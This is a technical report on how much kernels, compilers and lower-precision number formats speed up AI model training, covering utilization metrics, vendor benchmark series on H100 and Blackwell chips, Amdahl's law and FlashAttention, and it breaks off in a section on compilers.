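# Estimating how much kernels, compilers and lower precision add to AI training efficiency

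## What does it mean for software to make training more efficient?

Training a large language model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices of numbers on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), supplied mainly by NVIDIA. The length of a training run depends on how much arithmetic the model needs, how many chips share it, and how close those chips come to the speed on their specification sheet. This last factor depends largely on software. Engineers can rewrite the low-level code to finish a run days or weeks sooner, using the same chips and producing the same model.

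The usual unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a chip does per second, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. A chip's peak is the highest FLOP/s its specification lists for a given number format.

Researchers usually distinguish faster software from better algorithms. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022), a survey of more than 200 papers, counts a change as algorithmic if it alters what the training program computes. Changes to the data, the architecture or the optimizer (the rule that updates the model after each batch) do this, while work on hardware and implementation makes the same computation run faster. Lower numerical precision doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the operations are nominally the same but the chip rounds their results more coarsely,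 so the trained model can come out slightly different.

### Kernels, compilers and number formats

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication or a normalization (which rescales a layer's outputs). It reads its inputs from the GPU's main memory, computes, and writes the result back. For simple operations, the reading and writing take nearly all the time. *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (He, 2022) gives the example of taking the cosine of a list of numbers twice. Merging the two kernels into one reduces the passes over memory from four to two, so the computation runs about twice as fast and gives the same result.

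This merging is called operator fusion, and He, who was working on PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks, ranked it as the most important optimization in deep learning compilers. A compiler is software that turns a model's code into kernels and determines which operations to merge and in what order to run them. It can only merge operations that are available to it in advance, so PyTorch's default mode, which runs operations one at a time, doesn't allow fusion. In 2022 He still thought that people writing kernels by hand found better fusions than any automated system.

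The number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses 4. Using fewer bits per number leaves fewer bytes to move and store, and recent chips also do arithmetic faster in the smaller formats. The peak of NVIDIA's H100 is about 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and twice that in FP8. However, the smaller formats have a narrower range and coarser steps. Some compensate with a scale factor shared by a block of numbers, and training programs generally keep some of the work in higher precision. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can run the large multiplications in MXFP8, an 8-bit format with such block scales, while the optimizer updates a 32-bit copy of every weight.

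### Why a chip runs below its peak

Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, calculate the H100's peak by multiplying its 132 processing units by 4,096 FLOP per clock cycle in each unit and by 1.83 billion cycles per second, which gives 989.4 TFLOP/s. That clock speed is optimistic, because the chip slows down to stay within its power and temperature limits. During a sustained large multiplication in BF16, their H100 averaged about 1.35 billion cycles per second. At that speed, even a kernel that wasted no cycles would reach only 74% of the peak.

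Memory bandwidth is the next constraint. NVIDIA lists the H100's as 3.35 terabytes per second, or about 1.7 trillion BF16 numbers per second. To run at its peak rate, the chip has to perform roughly 590 FLOP on each number it moves. Large matrix multiplications can do this because they reuse each number many times, but normalizations and other element-by-element operations can't. Horace He cites measurements on the language model BERT in which everything other than matrix multiplication made up 0.2% of the FLOP, but normalizations ran at 1/250 of the FLOP rate of matrix multiplications, and element-by-element operations at 1/700.

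Training time doesn't always rise and fall with FLOP, as Bartoldson and colleagues showed on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. When they replaced its large matrices with pairs of smaller ones, the FLOP count fell considerably but the network got slower. Removing its normalization steps made it noticeably faster, though the FLOP count hardly changed. Time did grow in proportion to FLOP for single multiplications of matrices about 4,096 wide or more, so the mismatch is worst for small operations.

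Launch overhead also slows small operations. A conventional processor (the CPU) launches each kernel on the GPU. It can queue large kernels far enough ahead that the GPU doesn't wait, but the GPU sits idle if the kernels are small or if the CPU needs a result back before it can continue. Tao and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, ran into this problem with mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of many sub-networks, the experts. Their older code copied the router's counts to the CPU to calculate the size of the next multiplication, and the GPU stalled each time. Keeping the counts on the GPU removed the stalls. The cause can also be a simple oversight. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model on 256 H100s whose developers had left a debugging flag on, and deleting it raised utilization by a factor of 2.5.

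Chips also have to exchange partial results within each training step and combine their updates at the end, which takes up hardware. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used up to 20 of each chip's processing units for communication when it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips. Each step took 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds when chips sat idle waiting for others that held earlier or later layers of the model, a delay called a pipeline bubble. The standard remedy is to run communication and computation at the same time, but Tao and colleagues found cases where this slowed the kernels by more than the communication time it hid.

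### From FLOP to days

For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the amount of arithmetic follows from a simple count. Each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token on the way forward through the network, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, needs twice as many. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

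**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists nearly the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for a token are counted.

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) compares the arithmetic that a run gets through with what its chips could do at their peak. With throughput as the number of tokens per second across the whole cluster,

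**MFU = throughput × FLOP per token ÷ (chips × peak)**

and, turned round,

**training time = training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak × MFU)**

Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On 2,000 H100s in BF16, at 40% MFU, the run takes about 92 days. If better kernels raise MFU to 50%, the run takes about 74 days, saving about 880,000 chip-hours. Throughput rises by 25%, from roughly 940 to 1,180 tokens per second per chip, while the FLOP count and the model stay the same.

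Both percentages are realistic for a well-run job, though not typical of all jobs. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, report an MFU of 53.7% for Llama 3 70B in BF16 on 2,048 H100s, and attribute larger gains than the one in the example to rewritten kernels and communication libraries. Those runs used NVIDIA's own scripts on NVIDIA's own cluster, so they are close to a best case. Pedersen and colleagues found that training MFU on a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% they regard as healthy.

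The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, which can take up more memory than the chip has. The software can discard them and compute them again when needed. MFU deliberately excludes this recomputation and counts only one forward and one backward pass, however the software runs them. The paper by Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) on Google's PaLM model introduced MFU with this exclusion, and *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) keeps it. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation that the chip performs, including repeats.

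The difference between MFU and HFU matters a good deal when an improvement comes from repeating less computation. Korthikanti and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 530 billion parameters on 2,240 A100s, the generation before the H100. With full recomputation, MFU was 42.1%. They then changed how the chips divided up the activations, and recomputed only the parts that took a lot of memory but little arithmetic. MFU rose to 54.2%, and training went 29% faster. HFU, however, fell slightly, from around 56% to around 55%, because it had counted the repeated forward pass in full recomputation, which adds about a third to the FLOP.

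Neither measure gives the share of time a cluster spends doing useful work. Chips fail, runs restart from a saved copy, and data arrives late. MFU figures often describe steady running between such events. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives pretraining MFU as 21% in the steady state and 18% when the average includes the slow steps after restarts. Neither number covers time when no step ran. The 92 days above therefore count only computing time. If the cluster trains for only 90% of the calendar, the same work takes 102 days.

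### How utilization figures mislead

The most common source of trouble is the peak in the denominator. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16. According to a footnote, which also appears in an edition of the sheet from NVIDIA (2024), this figure assumes sparsity, and the chip does half as much without it. Sparsity here is a fixed pattern in which two of every four weights are zero, so the hardware can skip them. Ordinary training doesn't use this pattern. Mixture-of-experts models don't qualify either, as Tao and colleagues point out, because a token skips whole experts but the matrices inside the chosen ones are full. Dividing by the sparse peak instead of the dense one turns 40% MFU into 20%. The figure is also ambiguous on its own, because 1,979 TFLOP/s is the H100's peak for FP8 without sparsity.

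When number formats differ, MFU can fall even as throughput rises, even if everybody uses the correct peaks. Patel and Nishball's Llama 3 70B benchmark reached 53.7% MFU in BF16 but only 35.5% in FP8. Multiplying each percentage by its format's peak gives roughly 530 TFLOP/s per chip for BF16 and 700 for FP8, so the FP8 run was about 32% faster. For debugging, Pedersen and colleagues switched 6,144 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips from a mixture of NVFP4, FP8 and BF16 to BF16 alone. The chips performed about as many FLOP per second as before, but reported MFU rose because BF16 has a lower peak.

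One way around this is to divide by the BF16 peak whatever the format. Tao and colleagues do this for their MXFP8 runs, as does *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), which explicitly warns that the result measures effective throughput and not how busy the chip's 4-bit circuits are. This method keeps comparisons on one chip fair, but the percentage can exceed 100.

The numerator is also ambiguous because of attention, the mechanism through which a model relates each token to the others in its text. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, since that part grows with the length of the text and involves no parameters. The omitted part was about 2% of the total for Beam, but 15% to 27% for the three small models in *ForgeTrain* (2026), which have between 130 million and a billion parameters. Those who include it must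 decide whether to count the full attention matrix. In a language model each token is compared only with earlier ones, so nearly half of the matrix is zero and efficient kernels skip it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared formulas and found that one widely used convention matches the efficient computation, while two others count the full matrix. For DeepSeek-V3, counting the full matrix raises the calculated efficiency of the same run from 38.94% to 43.73%. Both figures use the BF16 peak, although DeepSeek trained largely in FP8.

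The table applies these choices to a single run, the 70-billion-parameter example at 942 tokens per second per chip. The assumptions are 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and texts of 8,192 tokens.

| What goes into the calculation | FLOP per token | Peak (TFLOP/s) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters | 4.20 × 10¹¹ | 989 | 40% |
| The same, plus half the attention matrix | 4.52 × 10¹¹ | 989 | 43% |
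| The same, plus the full attention matrix | 4.84 × 10¹¹ | 989 | 46% |
| 6 × parameters, with the sparse peak | 4.20 × 10¹¹ | 1,979 | 20% |

Mistakes can have a larger effect than any of this. One job in Pedersen and colleagues' data, a mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs, had a reported MFU of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet. The model shrank its data to a quarter of the width before passing it to the experts, but the software that counted FLOP didn't account for this. With the count corrected, MFU was 18.45%. Definitions of time also vary. For Google's TPU chips, the tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) divides by only the time the chip spent computing. This excludes idle time, so the result isn't comparable with an ordinary MFU.

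Tokens per second, with the model, text length and chips held fixed, avoids all of these choices and is measured directly. It still needs repeated measurement. Tao and colleagues launched the same configuration three times and got 855, 781 and 740 TFLOP/s per GPU. They suspected a problem in the environment but never established the cause, and they used the highest value as their headline figure. The best launch was 16% faster than the worst, a gap as large as many of the gains people claim for a new kernel.

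## How much faster do the same chips train after software updates?

The most direct way to measure a software gain is to train the same model on the same chips with an older and a newer software release. NVIDIA ran most of the published comparisons or supplied the code for them. Throughput rose by roughly 25% to 60% in about a year where developers were still tuning the software for a chip or a type of model, and by a few percent where it was already well tuned.

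### The H100 from 2023 to 2026

In the best-known series, Patel and Nishball, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, trained GPT-3 175B on 128 H100s with successive versions of NeMo, NVIDIA's training framework, from January to December 2024. Four copies of the model ran on 32 chips each, and each step processed 256 texts of 2,048 tokens. In BF16, MFU rose from 34% to 54%, and they reported a 57% rise in throughput. In FP8, MFU rose from 29.5% to 39.5% and throughput rose by 34%, which cut the cost of training on GPT-3's original 300 billion tokens from $218,000 to $162,000.

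Within each format, the model, chips and batch stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of software about as well as any public one does. It isn't independent, because the scripts and the cluster were again NVIDIA's. Multiplying each MFU by its format's peak throughput shows FP8 running 74% faster than BF16 in January but only 46% faster in December, which suggests that BF16 gained more partly because its code started out less optimized.

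Much of the gain seems to have come before the summer. For the same FP8 job on 128 chips, NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks* lists 716 tokens per second per chip with the July 2024 release. *Performance Summary for Large Language Models* gives 747 for September, and NVIDIA lists 794 for December. Throughput therefore rose 11% in those five months, out of a 34% gain for the year. On 512 chips with a larger batch, it rose only 3% over the same releases, from 825 to 850.

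NVIDIA's benchmark engineers seem to have had faster code in mid-2023 than its customers could download in January 2024, so part of the 2024 gain may be the public release catching up. The evidence comes from MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, in which companies compete to train a given model to a given quality. NVIDIA reports that its GPT-3 175B entry on 512 H100s became 27% faster in the year to mid-2024 and reached 904 TFLOP/s per chip, which implies about 710 a year earlier. Patel and Nishball's FP8 run reached about 580 with the January 2024 release. The MLPerf job used four times as many chips, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

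NVIDIA advertised up to 836 TFLOP/s with the January release on the H200, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. So GPT-3 175B on 128 chips was probably one of the less well-tuned jobs for that release.

NVIDIA attributes its 27% MLPerf gain to better FP8 kernels, CUDA Graphs (which launch many kernels with a single CPU operation) and a setting that redistributes power within the chip. Power is easy to overlook when the chips are nominally the same. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of participants' statements, the benchmarking firm KRAI compares two close relatives of the H100. A fine-tuning job took 30% to 35% longer on GH200s, drawing about 510 watts each, than on H200s, drawing about 700. KRAI thinks the difference in power explains most of the slowdown.

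Training on the H100 sped up very little after 2024. Patel and Nishball found only a slight gain for Llama 3 8B between November 2024 and April 2025, about two years after the chip reached customers in volume. NVIDIA's figures for that model on eight H100s rose 7% in fourteen months, from 13,443 tokens per second per chip in September 2024 to 14,451 in November 2025. For Llama 3 70B on 64 H100s, NVIDIA lists 1,619 in September 2025 and 1,639 early in 2026. That 1% difference is far smaller than the spread Tao and colleagues saw between identical launches.

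### Blackwell chips and mixture-of-experts models

The largest recent gain is on the GB300, which belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. NVIDIA reports that in its own test on 256 chips, throughput in training DeepSeek-V3 rose 27% in three months of 2026, from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip. In a later post, NVIDIA puts the gain over six months at 1.5×.

That longer comparison starts from 1,088 TFLOP/s in the November 2025 release. The November run left out multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict further ahead and adds about 4% to the arithmetic per token. The gain in tokens per second is therefore 45%, from 4,357 to 6,338.

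Part of the speedup comes from lower precision, because NVIDIA's changes include a move to 8-bit arithmetic in attention and in the layer that produces the final predictions. The 1,648 figure is a best case, because the benchmark forces an even distribution of tokens among the experts. In an ordinary run, the router sends more tokens to some experts than to others, and the chips holding the less-used experts sit idle for part of the time.

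The gain seems to depend more on the model than on the chip. On the same GB300s, NVIDIA's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, in FP8 rose from 999 tokens per second per chip in November 2025 to 1,048 in June 2026. That is a 5% gain, while DeepSeek-V3 gained 45%. The split is the same on the older GB200. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* lists Llama 3 70B at 4,035 in April 2025 and 4,357 in early 2026, a gain of only 8%, though one would expect quick improvement on a chip that new. Llama 3 8B lost 5% on the GB200 between April and November 2025, while DeepSeek-V3 gained 24% between early 2026 and June.

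So a new chip doesn't always start out badly tuned. NVIDIA had evidently tuned Llama training before customers could run it on Blackwell. Mixture-of-experts training had more problems left to fix, including stalls while the CPU waits for the router's counts.

NVIDIA's public code trained DeepSeek-V3 more slowly per GPU than DeepSeek's own code had. DeepSeek, which released the model in December 2024, reported an MFU of 38.9%, or about 385 TFLOP/s per H800. In September 2025 NVIDIA listed 338 TFLOP/s for the same model on H100s, which have faster links than H800s. The two companies may count attention operations slightly differently, but a laboratory that had started from DeepSeek's code would have gained less from NVIDIA's later releases than NVIDIA's own series of results suggests.

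In some entries, the speedup depends heavily on the starting configuration. On the B200, another Blackwell chip, NVIDIA's figure for Qwen3 30B, a small mixture-of-experts model, rose from 9,691 to 26,695 tokens per second in a single patch release. The older configuration processed one text at a time on each chip and the newer one processed four, so the increase should not be counted as a 2.8-fold advance in training efficiency.

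The same goes for NVIDIA's claims of roughly sixfold and tenfold gains for DeepSeek-V3 in TorchTitan and JAX, two alternatives to its own Megatron Core software. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records as GB200 Efficiency Improves* reports that TorchTitan went from 199 to 1,197 TFLOP/s per chip, starting from what the article calls an unoptimised baseline. JAX went from 418 to 4,082 tokens per second per chip. That final speed equals 1,025 TFLOP/s, slightly less than the 1,088 Megatron Core had already reached in November 2025. Megatron Core reached 1,199 in February 2026.

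### Results from other companies

Lambda, a cloud provider, entered Llama 3.1 8B in two MLPerf rounds about seven months apart, using a rack of 72 GB300s both times. Its training time fell from 14.25 to 11.59 minutes, making the later run 23% faster. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v6.0* attributes this purely to software, although Lambda's statement to MLCommons credits "hardware and software improvements". The result is only partly independent because Lambda operated the machines but used NVIDIA's training software.

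AMD makes both the chips and the software in its series. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on the MI355X over the same seven months of 13% for training Llama 3.1 8B and 19% for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B. AMD switched from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic between the rounds, so better kernels probably account for only part of these gains. AMD's headline figure of 3.5× in a year also includes a change of chip.

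MLPerf times need careful interpretation. As MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* explains, the benchmark measures how fast a system reaches a target quality, and a system can get there sooner by processing fewer tokens. HPE, a server maker, showed this in the open division, where entrants may change the training recipe. It trained Llama 3.1 405B on one rack of GB300s in 475 minutes, then cut the time to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up phase at the start of the run. Using a smaller batch as well reduced it to 50 minutes. Neither change required the chips to process more tokens per second. The closed division prescribes most of these choices, so comparing its rounds is more informative, but it still doesn't measure throughput directly.

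The table collects the main series. The MLPerf rows come from training times and the others from throughput.

| Chips and model | Run by | Period | Gain | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 H100s, GPT-3 175B | NVIDIA | mid-2023 to mid-2024 (MLPerf) | 27% | power setting |
| 128 H100s, GPT-3 175B, BF16 | Patel and Nishball | Jan to Dec 2024 | 57% | nothing reported |
| 128 H100s, GPT-3 175B, FP8 | Patel and Nishball | Jan to Dec 2024 | 34% | nothing reported |
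| 64 H100s, Llama 3 70B, FP8 | NVIDIA | Sept 2025 to early 2026 | 1% | batch doubled |
| 64 GB200s, Llama 3 70B, FP8 | NVIDIA | Apr 2025 to early 2026 | 8% | batch doubled |
| 256 GB300s, DeepSeek-V3 | NVIDIA | Nov 2025 to June 2026 | 45% | more 8-bit arithmetic, extra model component |
| 72 GB300s, Llama 3.1 8B | Lambda | about seven months to June 2026 (MLPerf) | 23% | nothing reported |
| MI355X, Llama 3.1 8B | Arunachalam and colleagues | about seven months to June 2026 (MLPerf) | 13% | 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic |

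### Why the early rates don't continue

Growth of 57% a year could not have lasted. Another year at that rate would have taken the H100's MFU from 54% to about 85%, and the year after that to 133%. The practical ceiling is well below 100%, at about 74% for the power-limited H100 that Pedersen and colleagues measured.

The GB300 figures would reach the same limit sooner. A gain of 27% every three months compounds to 2.6× a year, and after two years throughput would be more than twice the chip's 8-bit peak. But the rise had already stopped by NVIDIA's August 2026 release, for which the company lists 1,635 TFLOP/s for DeepSeek-V3, slightly below the June figure.

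Engineers tend to remove the largest bottleneck first, so later fixes affect a smaller share of training time. The same rise in MFU also gives a larger percentage speedup when MFU starts low. Going from 20% to 30% increases throughput by half, while going from 50% to 60% increases it by a fifth. Rapid gains can return when the software has to support a new chip, framework or model, but they mostly recover speed that the hardware could have delivered from the start.

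### Reported utilization has barely risen

Developers' published figures don't show large training runs using a growing share of their chips' peak performance, even though one might expect this if software keeps making chips faster.

| Model | Year | MFU | Chips and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 2020 | 21% | V100s |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | 2021 | 30% | 2,240 A100s |
| Gopher 280B | 2021 | 33% | 4,096 TPU v3s |
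| PaLM 540B | 2022 | 46% | 6,144 TPU v4s |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 41% | about 16,000 H100s; 38% with very long texts |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2024 | 39% | 2,048 H800s; mostly FP8, but measured against the BF16 peak |
| Beam | 2026 | 21% | steady running; 18% with the slow steps after restarts |

Chowdhery and colleagues calculated the figures up to 2022 for their paper on PaLM, and Patel and Nishball quote Meta's for Llama 3. The other two come from the developers' own reports. Few developers disclose MFU, and those with poor figures have less reason to, so the table may overrepresent the better runs. Apart from GPT-3 and Beam, every value lies between 30% and 46%, and the highest dates from 2022. Meanwhile, the peak 16-bit throughput of NVIDIA's chips rose about eightfold from the V100 to the H100.

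Benchmarks usually report higher utilization than production runs. Patel and Nishball got 54% for Llama 3 405B in BF16 on up to 2,304 H100s, while Meta reported 41% for its pretraining. Their software was newer and Meta's cluster was about seven times larger, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

New chips make some of the old software obsolete. Much of the improvement Patel and Nishball describe came from kernels built on wgmma, an instruction for large matrix multiplications that NVIDIA introduced with the H100 generation. Kernels for the A100 didn't use it. Blackwell has a different instruction for the same purpose, so engineers had to rewrite the fastest kernels again. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball found that even the most advanced operators hadn't yet completed a very large training run on the GB200, because its software was immature and its hardware was unreliable.

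Peak throughput has also grown faster than the bandwidth that supplies chips with data. From the A100 to the H100, the BF16 peak rose 3.2-fold, while memory bandwidth rose about 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of direct links between chips rose 1.5-fold. Growth from the H100 to the GB300 was more balanced in BF16, with 2.5 times the peak, 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and twice the link bandwidth. The imbalance returned with smaller formats, as the GB300's 4-bit peak is 50% higher than the GB200's but its memory bandwidth is the same. When NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 405B in NVFP4 with its June 2026 release, the GB300 was only 21% faster than the GB200, so MFU against the 4-bit peak fell from 29% on the GB200 to 24% on the GB300.

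Clusters have grown too. CoreWeave, a cloud company, trained DeepSeek-V3 to the MLPerf target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s and in 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Training was 2.7 times faster with four times the chips, which CoreWeave describes as near-linear scaling. Some of the shortfall may come from larger batches, which can require more tokens to reach the same quality, but communication and waiting also increase with the number of chips. The loss is much smaller when the work per chip stays the same as the cluster grows. NVIDIA reports that throughput per chip fell by only 1.5% between 256 and 1,024 GB300s.

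Moving from dense models to mixtures of experts lowers MFU further. With NVIDIA's September 2025 release, 1,024 H100s reached 763 TFLOP/s per chip on the dense Llama 3.1 405B and 338 on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, both in FP8. Developers accept the lower MFU because DeepSeek-V3 has only about 37 billion active parameters and so needs far less arithmetic per token.

### Old software on new chips

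Flat MFU and large software gains are compatible because they answer different questions. A fixed-chip series compares this year's software with last year's on the same hardware. The record of large runs compares this year's software on new chips with last year's software on old ones. Two effects multiply in it:

**change in MFU = loss from moving to the new chip × gain from new software on that chip**

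The A100 and the H100 give a rough example. In 2022, Korthikanti and colleagues reached an MFU of 54.2% on A100s. On H100s, Patel and Nishball measured 34% with software from January 2024 and 54% with software from that December. Moving to the new chip multiplied MFU by about 0.63, and a year of software work multiplied it by about 1.59. These changes cancel out, so comparing only the first and last MFU figures would miss the software gain. Each A100 delivered about 170 TFLOP/s, while each H100 delivered 340 with the early software and 530 with the later software. Without the software work, the H100 would have been twice as fast as the A100 instead of three times.

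This example exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because the A100 job trained a larger model on a larger cluster and January 2024 was a low point for NVIDIA's public code. MFU fell less with the GB200. In an MLPerf comparison of Llama 3.1 405B on 512 chips, NVIDIA found the GB200 2.2 times faster than chips of the H100's generation. Its peak is about 2.5 times theirs, so its MFU was about 12% lower.

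These two cases give a rough estimate of how much software has to raise throughput just to keep MFU level. Making up a loss of 12% to 37% takes a 14% to 59% increase in throughput on the new chip, or about 7% to 26% a year with a new generation about every two years. The estimate is based on two transitions, both measured with NVIDIA's code. It leaves out larger clusters and harder models, which would raise the amount needed.

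Two entries in the table of large runs are nearly the same job on identical hardware, and they support this account. Korthikanti and colleagues' A100 job used the same model size and number of chips as Megatron-Turing NLG but ran about 80% faster, at 54% MFU instead of 30%. The record of large runs doesn't include that improvement because most developers had moved to other chips by the time they reported their next big models.

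Nobody has retrained a recent frontier model with old kernels, though, so the offset in large runs remains an inference. MFU could also be flat because engineers tune each new cluster until it reaches a level they consider normal, then turn to other work. Consistent with this, most of the published runs fall in or near the range that Pedersen and colleagues regard as healthy. If so, software still makes up for the losses of each new hardware generation, but the level MFU reaches depends on what engineers' time is worth as well as on the hardware's limits.

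Vendors' comparisons can mix gains from software with gains from newer chips. NVIDIA describes the GB300's 1,648 TFLOP/s on DeepSeek-V3 as about three times the throughput of the GB200, for which it gives an earlier result of 606 TFLOP/s. With the June 2026 release, the GB200 reached 1,292 TFLOP/s. Better software and configuration on the GB200 account for a factor of 2.1, and the newer chip for a factor of 1.3.

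## How much of a gain belongs to one kernel or one compiler?

NVIDIA's software releases bundle many changes, so their total gains don't show how much any one change contributed. People who write a new kernel usually publish how much faster it runs on its own. That figure overstates the kernel's effect on training, because everything else in the training step takes as long as before.

### From a kernel's speed-up to a training step

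Amdahl's law, which goes back to the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole step:

**S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

Here p is the share of step time that the kernel took before the change, s is how many times faster the kernel became, and S is how many times faster the whole step became. Suppose attention takes 20% of the step and a new kernel runs it three times as fast. Attention then takes 6.7% of the original step time and the rest still takes 80%, so the new step takes 86.7% as long as the old one and throughput rises by about 15%. Even an attention kernel that took no time would raise throughput by only 25%.

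The table gives the rise in throughput for other shares and speed-ups.

| Kernel's share of step time | Kernel 1.3× faster | Kernel 3× faster | Kernel takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% | 100% |

Each repeat of the same speed-up raises throughput by less. After the first threefold speed-up in the example, attention takes 7.7% of the shortened step, so a second threefold speed-up would raise throughput by another 5%.

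The law also assumes that the kernel's time adds to the length of the step, which often isn't true on a cluster. If the chips compute for 8 seconds and, at the same time, exchange data over the network for 10 seconds, the step lasts 10 seconds. Halving the computing time wouldn't shorten the step unless communication also got faster.

Waiting for other chips has a similar effect. NVIDIA found that as its kernels got faster, the imbalance between chips holding different layers of the model became more pronounced. *MegaScale* (2024), a paper on ByteDance's system for training with more than 10,000 GPUs, describes another case. Some machines took about 10% longer than others to do the same calculation, and the rest had to wait for them. Removing the slow machines improved MFU by about 0.7%, with no change to any kernel.

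### FlashAttention

The best-documented example of a single fast kernel is FlashAttention. Ordinary attention code calculates a score for every pair of tokens, writes the whole matrix of scores to memory, and reads it back to turn the scores into weights with the softmax function. FlashAttention processes the matrix in small tiles instead. *AVO* (2026), a paper on automated kernel search, explains that the kernel keeps a running maximum and sum for each row, so it can apply softmax without having the whole row at once.

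*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a kernel that computed attention in GPT-2 up to 7.6 times as fast as PyTorch's implementation on an A100. The speedup for training as a whole was smaller and depended on the baseline. The smallest GPT-2 trained 3.5 times as fast as with Hugging Face's widely used implementation, but only 1.7 times as fast as with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, which was already better tuned. BERT-large, which processes shorter texts, trained 15% faster than in NVIDIA's record run for MLPerf.

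Dao (2023) followed with *FlashAttention-2*, which runs about twice as fast as the first version. He used each version to train models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on eight A100s. With texts of 2,000 tokens, the new version increased throughput by 4% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger. With texts of 8,000 tokens, it increased throughput by 29% for both.

Amdahl's law can be turned round to estimate how much of the step the kernel must have taken:

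**p = (1 − 1 ÷ S) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ s)**

If the kernel made attention twice as fast in every case, attention took about 7% of the smaller model's step time with short texts and about 45% with long ones. These shares are rough because the kernel's speed-up varies with text length. Because attention's share differs so much, the same kernel can barely speed up one training run and speed up another substantially.

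Later versions of FlashAttention mostly adapt it to new chips. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) made the forward pass 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the H100. *FlashAttention-4* (2026), written for Blackwell, runs up to 1.3 times as fast as the attention kernel in NVIDIA's library. All these speedups are for the kernel alone.

Amdahl's law also applies inside the kernel. *Attn-QAT* (2026) describes an attention kernel for inference on Blackwell chips that does part of its arithmetic in 4-bit numbers. The B200 multiplies 4-bit matrices four times as fast as BF16 ones, but the 4-bit kernel was at most 1.3 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 in BF16. Softmax limited the speedup because it needs an exponential for every score, and the B200 calculates exponentials no faster than the H100, although it multiplies matrices about twice as fast. Converting the second of attention's two matrix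 multiplications to 4 bits as well made the kernel slower than the BF16 version, because the conversion added work to the softmax stage.

On the B300, the same team reached 1.74×. *FLAMIA* (2026), which adapts that kernel for training, reports that each of the B300's processing units can do 32 exponentials per clock cycle, compared with 16 on the B200.

The newest improvements to the BF16 kernel are much smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 across 24 test cases on a B200. When tokens could attend only to earlier tokens, as in language models, the backward pass was 8% faster but the forward pass was 1.5% slower. If attention took 20% of a training step, a 7.3% faster kernel would raise training throughput by 1.4%.

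Some studies measure more than one kernel but less than a full training step. *Unleashing Scalable Context Parallelism for Foundation Models Pre-Training via FCP* (2026) measures attention across 128 chips, including the time some chips spend waiting for others that have more work. Four successive changes raised attention's MFU in the forward pass from 29% to 75%, with gains of 64%, 29%, 10% and 7%, and doubled it in the backward pass. Attention therefore ran 2 to 2.6 times as fast, which would make training 11% to 14% faster if attention had taken 20% of step time. The actual share was probably larger, since the system is designed for long texts.

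### Compilers

A compiler works on the whole model, so its developers can measure its effect by switching it on and off. Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this for PyTorch's built-in compiler in *PyTorch 2*. Across more than 180 models on a single A100, compiled training ran 1.41 times as fast on average as training in PyTorch's default mode.

That average is weak evidence of the gain for large language models. Many of the 180 models are small, and small models tend to gain more from merging operations. The default mode is also a weak baseline, because a laboratory that has already written its own merged kernels gains less from the compiler.

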